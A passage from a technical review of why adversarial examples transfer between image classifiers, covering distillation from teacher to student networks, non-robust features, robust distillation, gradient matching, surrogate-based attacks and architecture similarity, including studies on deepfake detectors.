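| (0, 4), the teacher's own start | (3, 4) | 5 | 1 | −5ε | 0.6 |
| (0, −4) | (3, −4) | 5 | −0.28 | +1.4ε | 0.6 |

All three students match the teacher perfectly on the data. The first weight, which they all learned, contributes a loss of $1.8\varepsilon$ for each. The rest comes from the second weight, which distillation did not change. It adds nothing for the student that started at zero, a further loss of $3.2\varepsilon$ for the one that started where the teacher did, and a gain of $3.2\varepsilon$ for the one that started on the opposite side.

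The last column shows how two steps of the boundary argument can fail. The student that ends at (3, 0) matches every score, but its boundary is farther away, so matching the scores did not make the distances match. The student that ends at (3, −4) matches every score and distance, but its boundary is the mirror image of the teacher's. This is possible because two different boundaries touch all the circles when all the points lie on one line.

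The example also shows that an attack can transfer without the student inheriting the weakness from the teacher. An independent student that starts at (0, 0) and learns from true labels (positive to the right, negative to the left) ends at $(c, 0)$ for some positive $c$. Its alignment with the teacher is also 0.6. At the point (1, 0), its score starts at $c$ and the attack lowers it by $0.6c\varepsilon$, so its answer flips once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.67, just as the distilled student's does. Imitating the teacher adds nothing to transfer here because the data vary along a single axis, where the labels already determine the boundary. Imitation can add to transfer only if the data vary in several directions and the labels leave open how much weight each should get. The student then learns those weights from the teacher's scores, including any that make the teacher easy to attack.

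Deep networks don't have one weight per direction, and many developers use weight decay, which slowly shrinks weights that don't help fit the data and would eventually remove the second weight in this example. Still, the example helps interpret one of Stanton and colleagues' results. They gave ResNet-20 students the teacher's initial weights, and agreement on test images was 77.1%, against 77.2% for students with random starting weights. Agreement on unaltered images can't show whether a shared start matters, because the three linear students also agree with their teacher equally well on the data and differ only when an attacker moves a point off it.

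### Evidence that students learn more than values

There is evidence, however, that students do learn how a teacher responds to changes the students never saw in training. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet50 teacher on photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, then distilled it into ResNet18s using unaltered photographs. They measured how often each network gave the same answer before and after a colour change. The teacher did so for 92.5% of images, and a student trained without a teacher did so for 71.3%. Students trained by output matching reached 82.1%, and those trained with the contrastive loss reached 79.5%. Students scored considerably lower when their teacher had not trained on altered colours, so the stability came from the teacher and not from distillation in general.

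A likely reason is that a deep network applies the same filters to every image. Adjusting them to match the teacher on one photograph changes the network's response to many others, including altered versions of the same photograph. In this respect, the linear example understates how much the student can learn from the teacher. However, ordinary photographs already vary in lighting and colour, so the training images did contain information about these directions, but they may contain much less about the fine patterns in an adversarial perturbation.

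Ojha and colleagues also compared decision boundaries directly. Their teacher learned to read plain digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, while its students trained only on plain digits. They picked three images at random, took the plane through them in image space, and measured how much two networks' predictions overlapped on it (1 means complete overlap). The table gives averages over 50 such planes.

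| Images | Independent | Output matching | Feature matching | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

On plain digits, distillation barely changed the overlap, and the contrastive loss slightly reduced it. The large gains came on images the students were not trained on. Some of that gain may reflect accuracy, because distilled students also got better at classifying these digits, and two networks that are both right will overlap. A more important limitation is that the method measures overlap only within planes through three real images. Those planes contain the directions from one digit to another, but an adversarial perturbation mostly points out of them.

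The last step, step 4, infers shared mistakes from similar boundaries. An attack that stops as soon as the teacher's answer changes leaves the image just past the teacher's boundary, so even a slight difference in the student's boundary could leave the image on the correct side. Attacks that use their whole perturbation budget push the image further across. Demontis and colleagues chose this kind for their tests because images that the source model misclassifies with high confidence transfer better. Step 4 is therefore more reliable for PGD with a large budget than for attacks that seek the smallest change.

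### Non-robust features

The boundary argument explains why imitation might add to transfer, but it doesn't explain the larger part of the effect, the transfer between networks that never imitated each other. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed an explanation based on the data.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

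$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. The shape of a dog's ears might be a robust feature. A non-robust one might be a faint regularity in the texture of its fur that predicts "dog" quite well but that an attacker can reverse without visibly changing the picture. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both kinds. Two networks that learn from the same data are likely to find many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features fools both networks.

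To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They chose a target class for each training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and then relabelled it as that class. For example, a clear picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images still achieved good accuracy on the unaltered test images with their true labels.

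In one version they chose the target class at random, so the visible content was useless for predicting the label. In another they replaced each class with a fixed other class, so that all the dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. A network that relied on the visible content would then call real dogs cats and get almost every test image wrong. Only the perturbations in the training set could have taught the new network to recognise real cats, so they must have contained patterns that real cats also have.

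Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and again found that the trained networks did better on the original test images than the visible content could explain. They had less success with a companion experiment. Ordinary training on images stripped of non-robust features is supposed to produce a robust network, but at a perturbation budget of 8/255, theirs classified 2.0% of attacked images correctly, against 61.6% for a network trained on attacked images. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained in the stripped images.

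The relabelling experiment is close to distillation, although Ilyas and colleagues don't present it that way. Every label in the new training set is the class that the attacked classifier assigns to the altered image, so the new network is in effect a student learning from a teacher's hard labels. The perturbations make the teacher's non-robust features strong enough to decide those labels. Normal distillation uses unperturbed images, so the same features cause only small differences in the soft labels. If a photograph of a cat contains a trace of the texture that the teacher associates with dogs, the teacher may raise the probability of "dog" from 2% to 5%, information that the true label doesn't contain. Over a million photographs, these differences could lead the student to give each non-robust feature about the same weight as the teacher does, whereas an independent student would weight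 the features in its own way.

This would explain why, in the ImageNet results, most of the transfer occurred without a teacher and distillation added a smaller amount. Shared data would produce most of the transfer, and soft labels would add the rest by aligning how heavily the two networks rely on the same features. This remains a conjecture because no one has measured that reliance in a teacher and its student.

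### Where the two accounts disagree

The two explanations are compatible in many cases, since a network's features determine its decision boundary. They differ over weaknesses unrelated to the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that such weaknesses exist, citing adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran built without using non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues call these weaknesses adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific to one set of weights.

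To tell bugs from features, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seeds. They compared the four networks' average output on each image before and after the attack. If the average output changed about as much as it would between real images of the two classes, the perturbation had altered features that all the networks use. If it hardly changed, the perturbation had exploited a bug. With a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, weak attacks often exploited bugs, while stronger ones mostly altered features.

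Adversarial images built specifically not to transfer were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to images they had already attacked. Ordinary adversarial images kept the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time, but those built not to transfer lost it, and the network went back to the correct answer in 86% of cases.

Suppose an attacker tries a teacher's bugs on its distilled student. If the student acquires the teacher's boundary, as the geometric argument holds, it should also acquire the blind spots, so the bugs should fool it more often than they fool an independent student. If imitation passes on only features that occur in the training images, the bugs should fool the distilled student no more often than the independent one. Crawford and colleagues tested no distilled students. The closest evidence is the fingerprinting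 work by Lukas's group, whose images fooled copies of a network twice as often as independent networks at a small budget. That shows that copies inherit something particular to the original, but this could be the way the original weights ordinary features.

The accounts also differ on which training images should work. If the student only needs to learn where the boundary lies, any image that draws an informative output from the teacher should help, even one that shows nothing recognisable, whereas a student that needs to learn features must see images that contain them. When Stanton and colleagues added noise or unrelated pictures to the distillation images, the student agreed with the teacher less than it did with flips and crops alone. This fits the feature account better, although they attribute the drop to the teacher being harder to match on such images.

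In the linear example, the teacher's second weight is a bug in Crawford's sense. The data never vary in that direction, so the weight does not help predict the labels, and the teacher has it only because of its starting weights. The student that started from the same weights also had the bug, but students that started elsewhere did not acquire it, however well they matched the teacher's scores. If deep networks behave at all similarly, soft labels would pass on a teacher's non-robust features, but its bugs would reach the student mainly through shared starting weights.

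## Two tests of the explanation: robust teachers and attacks built on the student

If a student inherits its teacher's weaknesses by learning its decision boundary, it should also inherit some of the resistance of a teacher that withstands attacks. Adversarial images made on the student should also fool the teacher.

Developers make a network resistant through adversarial training, in which they attack each training image and train the network on the result. They usually measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

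### Robustness learned from clean images

In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. It classified 76.5% of test images correctly when they were clean and 44.5% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. They then distilled it into MobileNetV2, which is designed for phones and has a fifth as many parameters, using only the teacher's outputs on clean images, without true labels. The student still reached 38.2% accuracy under attack, and a student with the teacher's own architecture reached 40.1%.

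When the teacher was an ordinary ResNet18, the same procedure gave students with a robust accuracy of 0.0%, so the resistance came from the robust teacher. The high temperature of 30 can't explain it, because these students were trained at the same temperature.

However, the result depended heavily on the teacher. An adversarially trained WideResNet, about four times the size of the ResNet18, had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, but its MobileNetV2 student had only 5.5%. Another WideResNet, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, had a robust accuracy of 56.6%, and its student had 21.7%. On CIFAR-100, the teacher had 28.4% and the student 1.3%, but this student had learned poorly overall, classifying only a quarter of clean images correctly.

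The student with 5.5% classified 92.5% of clean images correctly, eight points more than its teacher and about what MobileNetV2 achieves with ordinary training. It evidently learned little from the teacher beyond the labels. Perhaps the large teacher's outputs on the training images hardly differed from the labels, as with the memorising teachers that Mason-Williams and colleagues studied. Goldblum and colleagues do not report how confident their teachers were, so this is a guess.

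### The opposite finding, and the weight on the labels

Two years later, Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) reported in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. On ImageNet, they distilled an adversarially trained ResNet50 into a ResNet18. With a perturbation budget of 0.003, less than one brightness level out of 255, robust accuracy was 59.4% for the teacher, 1.5% for the distilled student and 2.0% for an independent student.

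The two groups weighted the true labels differently. Shao and colleagues gave the labels and the teacher's outputs equal weight, while Goldblum's group normally ignored the labels. In an appendix, Goldblum and colleagues varied that weight for their ResNet18 teacher and MobileNetV2 student:

| Weight on the teacher's outputs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 76.9 | 38.2 |
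| 0.99 | 82.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.95 | 91.6 | 9.7 |
| 0.90 | 92.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.70 | 92.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.50 | 92.1 | 2.7 |

Giving the labels 1% of the weight lowered robust accuracy by ten points, and equal weights removed nearly all of it. This probably explains much of the disagreement, although neither paper makes the comparison. The two most closely matched experiments support this explanation. Both groups distilled a TRADES WideResNet with 84.9% clean accuracy into MobileNetV2 and used the same attack, and the student's robust accuracy was 21.7% without labels and 6.0% with equal weights. The runs may also have differed in temperature, but in Goldblum's tests without labels, robust accuracy stayed between 35% and 39% at temperatures from 1 to 100.

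Non-robust features would explain the damage. A robust teacher has learned not to rely on them, so a student trained only to match the teacher gains little by using them. Training on the labels rewards the use of these features, and the rise in clean accuracy from 77% to 92% suggests that the student uses them.

"Fails to preserve" is also too strong for Shao's own CIFAR-10 results. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for the TRADES teacher and for MobileNetV2 trained in four ways. The last two are gradient matching and distillation on attacked images, both discussed below.

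| Model | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 82.4 | 72.3 | 56.7 |
| Independent student | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard distillation | 42.7 | 12.6 | 6.0 |
| Gradient matching | 60.7 | 30.2 | 17.8 |
| Distillation on attacked images | 80.4 | 49.5 | 20.7 |

At the smallest budget, the distilled student beat the independently trained one by 35 points, even with half the loss weight on the labels. It lost most of the teacher's robustness but kept enough to show that some had transferred through the teacher's outputs. On ImageNet, the gain at the smallest budget was under one point, so almost no robustness transferred.

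### Why robustness is harder to copy than weakness

A student can fail to inherit robustness and still be vulnerable to every attack that works on its teacher. Suppose a linear teacher gives each input the score $3x_1$, and a linear student starts with weights (0, 4) and learns from points with $x_2 = 0$. The student ends with weights (3, 4) and matches the teacher's score on every training point. The strongest attack on the teacher, a step of length $\varepsilon$ in the negative $x_1$ direction, lowers both scores by $3\varepsilon$, so it transfers in full. An attacker who knows the student's weights can lower its score by $5\varepsilon$ with a step of the same length, because the student kept its initial weight of 4 on $x_2$, where the teacher's weight is 0.

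The teacher's attack needs the student to share only one damaging direction with the teacher, whereas a robust student must be nearly flat in every direction an attacker might choose. Shao's negative result is therefore weak evidence against inherited vulnerability, while Goldblum's positive result is fairly strong evidence that a student can learn something about slopes from the teacher's outputs on clean images.

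It is weaker evidence about how the student learns them. Goldblum and colleagues found that random flips and crops of the training images raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.1% to 38.2%, and that using adversarial images generated against the teacher gave 38.3%. If the student were copying the teacher's decision boundary, the adversarial images should have helped more than flips and crops, because they are pushed towards or across that boundary.

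### Matching the input gradients

Shao and colleagues proposed training the student on the slopes directly. They add a third term to the usual two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 L(S(x), y) + \lambda_2 \tau^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x), T(x)\big) + \lambda_3 \big\lVert \nabla_x L(S(x), y) - \nabla_x L(T(x), y) \big\rVert_2$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, KL is the distillation loss on the softened outputs, and $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ weight the terms. The new term is the length of the difference between the two networks' input gradients. Computing it during training requires the teacher's weights but no attacked images.

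On ImageNet, it raised the ResNet18 student's robust accuracy from 1.5% to 37.5% at a budget of 0.003, but lowered its clean accuracy from 66.3% to 54.2%. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 6.0% to 17.8% at the full budget, with no loss of clean accuracy. Much of what standard distillation leaves out concerns the gradients.

Shao and colleagues also measured that difference in gradients on 1,000 test images. It averaged 4.10 between the TRADES teacher and an independent student, 1.96 for a student trained by standard distillation, and 0.59 with gradient matching. So matching outputs, even with equal weight on the labels, roughly halved the distance between the student's gradients and the teacher's. This is the most direct measurement of the step that the boundary argument assumes, but it mixes direction with size. Robust networks tend to have small gradients, and if the teacher's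 were close to zero, the three figures would mostly reflect the size of the student's gradients. The cosine between the gradients would have measured direction alone.

Another result suggests that gradient size matters. With an ordinary vision transformer as teacher, gradient matching gave the ResNet18 a robust accuracy of 32.7%, compared with 24.6% for the transformer. A student that only copied its teacher would not be more robust than its teacher, so the gradient-matching term probably also smooths the student. A penalty on gradient size alone would be the natural control.

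The paper includes a proof that the student will be at least as robust as the teacher, under two assumptions. Both networks must be exactly linear throughout the region the attacker can reach, and the student must bring the whole loss to zero. The second assumption undercuts the result. If the loss is zero, the student gives the correct label a probability of 1, and so does the teacher, whose outputs it matches. The gradient of the classification loss is then zero for both networks, so matching the gradients does not show how the underlying scores change. The experiments support the method better than the proof does.

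### When a more robust teacher makes a worse student

Most later work on robust distillation trains the student on attacked images. In the version Goldblum and colleagues introduced, the developer attacks the student at each step and trains its output on the attacked image to match the teacher's output on the clean one. Their MobileNetV2 student reached a robust accuracy of 50.2%, higher than its ResNet18 teacher's and higher than the 46.9% it reached from adversarial training without a teacher. But the same method gave 44.6% with an ordinary teacher whose own robust accuracy was zero. Most of the student's robustness therefore came from the attacked images, which makes these results weaker evidence about copying.

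They do raise a puzzle, which Lee and Chung (2025) studied in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*. They used six methods to distill each of 15 publicly available robust teachers into ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. The table shows five of the teachers, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and width.

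| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy (%) | Transferable-sample ratio | Students' mean robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9 | 0.98 | 51.9 |
| WideResNet-34-15 | 60.4 | 0.81 | 48.8 |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 71.6 | 0.38 | 46.5 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7 | 0.20 | 43.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (one of four) | 63.4 | 0.15 | 42.1 |

The most robust teacher produced some of the least robust students, which scored below a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher (46.5%). Teacher size doesn't explain this, since the student averages ranged from 41.8% to 48.5% across the four WideResNet-28-10 teachers.

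The ratio in the third column tracks the students' results closely. Across all 15 teachers the correlation, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.94. Lee and Chung describe the ratio as the share of student-made adversarial examples that remain effective against the teacher, but their test isn't whether the teacher changes its answer. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation computed on the student and $\delta_T$ the one computed on the teacher. An image counts if

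$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\Vert\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\Vert\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

Under an attack built on the student, the teacher's output must be at least as close to its output under the worst attack built on the teacher itself as to its output on the clean image. A teacher can meet this condition and still classify the image correctly.

A high ratio may accompany a student's robustness without causing it. The ratio can only be measured on a trained student, so it could be high because the student has already learned well from its teacher. Lee and Chung tried to settle this by changing which images the student trained on. They trained a student of the WideResNet-94-16 for 90 passes through the data, sorted the training images by the test above, and continued training on one group, the other, or both. Final robust accuracy was 44.0% with the 4,839 images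 that passed, 43.1% with the 45,161 that failed, and 44.4% with all of them. Image for image, the ones that passed were far more useful, but changing the mix moved robust accuracy by little more than one percentage point, while the choice of teacher moved it by ten.

Their proposed remedy gives more weight to images on which the teacher is unsure under the student's attack, as measured by entropy, or how evenly the teacher's output spreads probability over the classes. With the WideResNet-28-10 in the table, the student reached 50.4%, compared with 44.8% for the best earlier method. Much of this gain came from averaging the student's weights over the later part of training. With the same averaging, the earlier method reached 48.2%, so weighting the images accounts for only about two points.

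In their 2026 paper on why robust teachers fail, Lee and Chung call the shortage of transferable examples a symptom. They trained 60 ResNet-18s with six robust methods, and all 60 got the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images wrong. The larger WideResNet-34-10 had only 1,559 such images, so which images can't be learned depends on the network. A large teacher may be confident on an image because it uses a robust feature that the small student cannot represent. The student can then match that confidence only by memorising incidental details of the image, which an attacker can exploit.

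They prove that this happens in a two-layer student network whose weights can never respond to one of two robust features. The student's error under attack goes to zero if the teacher is uncertain about images that contain only that feature, but stays near one half if the teacher is confident about them. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but it assumes from the start that the student cannot respond to the feature.

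Their experiments come closer to establishing a cause. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable CIFAR-10 images with unlearnable ones. As the share rose, the students of a confident teacher lost robust accuracy, but those of an uncertain teacher did not. The two teachers also differ in other ways, so an experiment in the earlier paper is stronger evidence. There, Lee and Chung mixed the true labels into the outputs of one good teacher, and the students overfitted more as the labels' share increased. In another test, a ResNet-18 learned from an earlier ResNet-18. The teacher reduced overfitting if it was saved at its peak, but increased it if it was saved at the end of training, after it had overfitted. The two networks had the same architecture, so the student could represent every feature the teacher had. Confidence alone seems to cause the harm, whether it comes from a better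 feature or from memorised data.

This fits Goldblum's results on clean images. When the loss includes true labels, or the teacher is certain on its training images, the student learns from something close to the plain labels and gains little of the teacher's robustness.

### From student to teacher

The transferable-sample ratio measures a kind of transfer from student to teacher. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.98, so imitation does not guarantee this transfer. Because the two networks' gradients can differ in size, transfer can also be stronger in one direction than in the other, as it is in segmentation with the DINOv2 models discussed later.

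Transfer from student to teacher matters to an attacker who can query the teacher but can't see its weights. The attacker can distil a private student from the teacher's outputs and compute the attack on that student. *Model Mimic Attack* (2024) repeats this in a loop, where the attacker trains a student, attacks it, tries the resulting images on the teacher, and adds those that fail to the training data with the teacher's outputs. The paper proves that if the student can learn well enough, the loop finds an adversarial example for the teacher after a finite number of rounds.

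A simplified argument shows how a guarantee of this kind can work. Call the score of the correct class minus the highest other score the margin, and assume three things:

- each new student has a positive margin at every earlier point where the teacher answered correctly;
- no student's margin changes by more than $K$ per unit of distance;
- in every round the attacker finds a point within the budget where the student's margin is $-m$ or lower.

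Each new point must then lie at least $m/K$ from every earlier failure, because the student's margin is positive at the earlier failures and $-m$ or lower at the new point. Only finitely many points that far apart fit inside the budget, so the teacher must give a wrong answer in some round.

The student has to agree with the teacher only at points the attacker has already tried. Their boundaries can differ everywhere else, and the loop still ends because only finitely many sufficiently different points fit within the attack budget. That number can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, about $10^{3780}$ points fit if two points need to differ by only 1/255 in a single pixel value.

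Even the limited agreement is a strong assumption, because the students that Stanton and colleagues trained often failed to match their teachers on the training images themselves. The third assumption requires a vulnerable teacher. If the teacher had no adversarial examples within the budget, the attacker would eventually run out of points to find. If the loop succeeds in a few rounds in practice, the student must resemble the teacher in ways this argument does not rely on.

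In *Teach Me to Trick* (2025), adversarial images built on a student distilled from two teachers fooled an unseen classifier 95% of the time, against 96% for images built on both teachers together. This shows that a small student can replace two larger networks as a source of generally transferable attacks. The classifier was neither of the teachers, so the result doesn't test whether attacks built on a student transfer back to its teachers. Crediting the 95% to distillation would also require knowing how often attacks built on an independently trained student fool the same classifier.

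The evidence from the reverse direction is therefore thin, and the case for output matching rests mainly on the robustness results, which support a limited version of it. A student can learn its teacher's slopes from outputs on clean images, but only where those outputs contain more information than the labels, and even a small weight on the labels can undo this. Inherited weakness seems to withstand training on labels better, since VGG19 passed some on to the students that Ojha and colleagues trained even though its outputs had little weight in their training. The feature account predicts this difference, because training on labels moves a student towards non-robust features, and so away from a robust teacher but closer to an ordinary one, which already uses those features.

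## What a shared architecture adds

Two networks can share an architecture to three degrees. They can have the same backbone, like two ResNet50s with different weights. They can belong to one family at different sizes, like ResNet50 and ResNet18, which is common in distillation. Or they can share only a broad type, such as both being convolutional or both being transformers. Any of these similarities might explain why so much transfer occurs without distillation.

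### How a common design could align gradients

Most vision networks begin with a linear layer, the stem, that applies a set of small filters at regular positions in the image. If the stem's output is $h = Wx + b$, the chain rule gives the input gradient as

$$\nabla_x L = W^{\top}\, \nabla_h L$$

The gradient at the pixels is therefore a weighted sum of the stem's filters, each placed where the network applied it. A ResNet applies 7-by-7-pixel filters at every second pixel, so they overlap. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and applies its filters once to each square. Two networks with the same kind of stem have gradients made of pieces of the same size in the same places, but the pieces match only if the filter weights are similar.

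Two experiments confirm that a transformer's weaknesses depend on the grid it divides images into. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, replaced one square of an image with an adversarial pattern of unrestricted strength. On DeiT, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, the pattern still worked when they moved it to another square of the grid, but lost its effect when they shifted it by one pixel. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compares patterns that cover one square with patterns that straddle four. The aligned patterns raised DeiT's loss much more, though both kinds reduced its accuracy to zero. However, the patterns that Gu and colleagues made hardly transferred to other models, aligned or not, so a common grid may not be enough for transfer. Both experiments used visible patches, which may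 behave differently from faint perturbations of the whole image.

Differences in receptive fields may also explain why attacks transfer poorly between architectures. A unit early in a convolutional network responds only to a small area of the image, whereas attention connects all of a transformer's squares from the first layer. In *Enabling Heterogeneous Adversarial Transferability via Feature Permutation Attacks*, Wu and Luo (2025) suggest that attacks built on convolutional networks fail on transformers because they neglect long-range relations. When they rearranged values inside a ResNet-50's feature maps during the attack, its success against the transformer ViT-B rose from 4.4% to 25.4%. But this version swapped only neighbouring values. Shuffling values across the whole map, which creates longer-range connections, reached only 16.4%, though Wu and Luo applied it to fewer channels and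 at a different layer. The neighbour swaps also raised success against VGG-19, another convolutional network, from 43% to 70%. Rearranging the values may simply stop the attack from fitting the ResNet-50 too closely.

Normalisation layers, which rescale features to a standard range, also affect transfer. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) attributes both effects to greater reliance on non-robust features. This finding concerns the effect of having the layer and doesn't show that sharing it makes two networks more alike.

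All of these explanations depend on the assumptions that a common design aligns gradients and that aligned gradients make attacks transfer. *FlyHack* (2026) reports gradient alignment and attack transfer for 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system, which share one architecture and training objective, and for six convolutional networks. The average gradient alignment was 0.14 between fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size. With a fixed perturbation budget, 61% of attacks transferred between fly models and 50% between same-size convolutional networks. When perturbations were scaled to the minimum that each source model required, 15% transferred between fly models and 29% between same-size convolutional networks. The convolutional averages come from only three pairs of networks, and all of these models differ greatly from ImageNet classifiers. Still, half of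 the fixed-budget attacks transferred between convolutional networks whose gradients were slightly opposed on average, so alignment at the original input can be a poor predictor of transfer.

### Which design choices group models together

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, avoided gradients and used transfer itself to measure how similar two networks are. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83% and attacked each with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. For models $A$ and $B$, the similarity score is

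$$\text{SAT}(A,B) = \ln\!\Big(100 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F_{A\to B} + F_{B\to A}\big)\Big)$$

where $F_{A\to B}$ is the share of images that $B$ misclassifies after an attack built on $A$, counting only images that both models classify correctly without an attack. A score of 4.6 means that every attack transfers.

They then described each network by 13 design choices and fitted a model that predicts how similar two networks are from the choices on which they differ. The broad type of architecture mattered most. The stem mattered about as much as basic components such as normalisation and attention, while depthwise convolution, a form of convolution that needs less computation, made little difference.

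Sorting the networks into ten groups by how adversarial examples transferred between them put ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 and the small DeiT with the larger one, so networks from one family stayed together at different sizes. Some groups mixed the broad types of architecture. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was grouped with Swin-T, a transformer that processes the image at several scales. Both have a stem that cuts the image into squares of 4 by 4 pixels, but they also use the same normalisation and activation function, so the stem may not be the reason. Two networks without attention, gMLP-S and ResMLP-S24, were grouped with the plain transformers that use the same 16-pixel squares. A transformer with 32-pixel squares was in a group of mostly convolutional networks.

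Hwang and colleagues also retrained two architectures in different ways. The typical fooling rates below are approximate percentages, converted back from their average scores.

| Pairs of models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, different random seed | 69 | 67 |
| Same architecture, different optimiser settings | 57 | 68 |
| Same architecture, different training regime | 26 | 31 |
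| All 69 architectures | 15 | 15 |

They conclude that architecture creates more diversity than training does. The figures can also be read differently, because a new training regime alone cut the ResNet-50 rate from 69% to 26%, and differences in architecture account for at most the further drop to 15%. But the new regimes included learning from around a billion unlabelled images, a bigger change than most of the training differences among the 69 models, so the comparison doesn't settle which matters more. It does show that two networks with the same architecture share most of their weaknesses only if their training was also similar.

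Hwang and colleagues' results on distillation mostly concern accuracy. They trained 25 small transformers, each with a different teacher. Students of transformer teachers tended to be more accurate when the teacher was more similar to a transformer of the student's kind (a correlation of 0.70, p = 0.08), while students of other teachers tended to be more accurate when the teacher was less similar to one (−0.51, p = 0.03). They did not test the teachers' adversarial examples on these students. In a separate check, a DeiT-S distilled from a convolutional network fell into the same group as the ordinary DeiT-S. The student's architecture evidently affected its group more than the teacher's did, although distillation may have moved the student somewhat closer to the teacher.

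### Sixty deepfake detectors

The 69 classifiers were all trained on ImageNet, so comparing them could not show how the effect of architecture compares with that of pretraining or training data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) varied all three. Its detectors are classifiers that label a face image as real or manipulated. They cover every combination of six backbones (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets each contain one type of manipulation, such as face swaps, and the fifth contains all four. This gives 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of different detectors.

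They built attacks on each detector to make 2,000 manipulated images pass as real, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used AutoAttack and, separately, CW-EOT, a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that has to work under small random changes to the image. The fooling rate covers only the manipulated images that the target detected before the attack.

The researchers compared matched pairs because two detectors with the same backbone may also share their pretraining, so simple averages would mislead. To measure the effect of the backbone, for example, they fixed the pretraining and training data of both source and target, then compared pairs with the same backbone to pairs with different ones. They repeated this for all 90 usable combinations and averaged the differences. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

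| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | CW-EOT minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 [18.88, 25.80] | 13.48 [9.71, 17.25] | −8.86 [−11.34, −6.37] |
| Pretraining | 9.39 [7.58, 11.20] | 21.25 [16.42, 26.09] | 11.86 [7.03, 16.70] |
| Training data | 3.19 [1.68, 4.70] | 19.03 [14.60, 23.46] | 15.84 [11.92, 19.76] |
| Broad type, with different backbones | 3.73 [1.70, 5.77] | 7.12 [4.35, 9.88] | 3.39 [−0.34, 7.11] |

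Every kind of sharing increased transfer under both attacks, and all eight effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Under AutoAttack, an exact backbone match had by far the largest effect. Under CW-EOT, shared pretraining and shared training data both had larger effects than an exact backbone match. These rankings held when Mamede and colleagues removed any one backbone or training set from the analysis. Under both attacks, matching the broad architecture type increased transfer much less than matching the exact backbone. The comparison has no separate category for models from the same family but of different sizes.

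The backbone figure combines the effects of shared architecture and shared pretrained weights. In 40 of the 90 combinations, source and target also had the same kind of pretraining, so detectors with the same backbone started from the same weights. This affects the pretraining figure less, because the backbones differed in 750 of its 870 comparisons, and those detectors could share only pretraining data and objective. Even if shared pretraining had added 100 points in each of the other 120 comparisons under CW-EOT, the gain across the 750 would still have to average more than 8 points to produce the overall average of 21.25.

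There is also reason for caution because Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, and many detectors were weak outside their own type of manipulation. Across all types, a detector ranked a random fake above a random real image 75% of the time on average, compared with 93% on the single type it was trained for. Since no detector was distilled from another, the figures describe what an independent student might share with a teacher and don't measure what imitation adds.

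### Why the ranking depends on the attack

AutoAttack can succeed with any pattern that changes the source's answer on the image exactly as it stands, including fine details that depend on where the source's filters fall. CW-EOT instead solves

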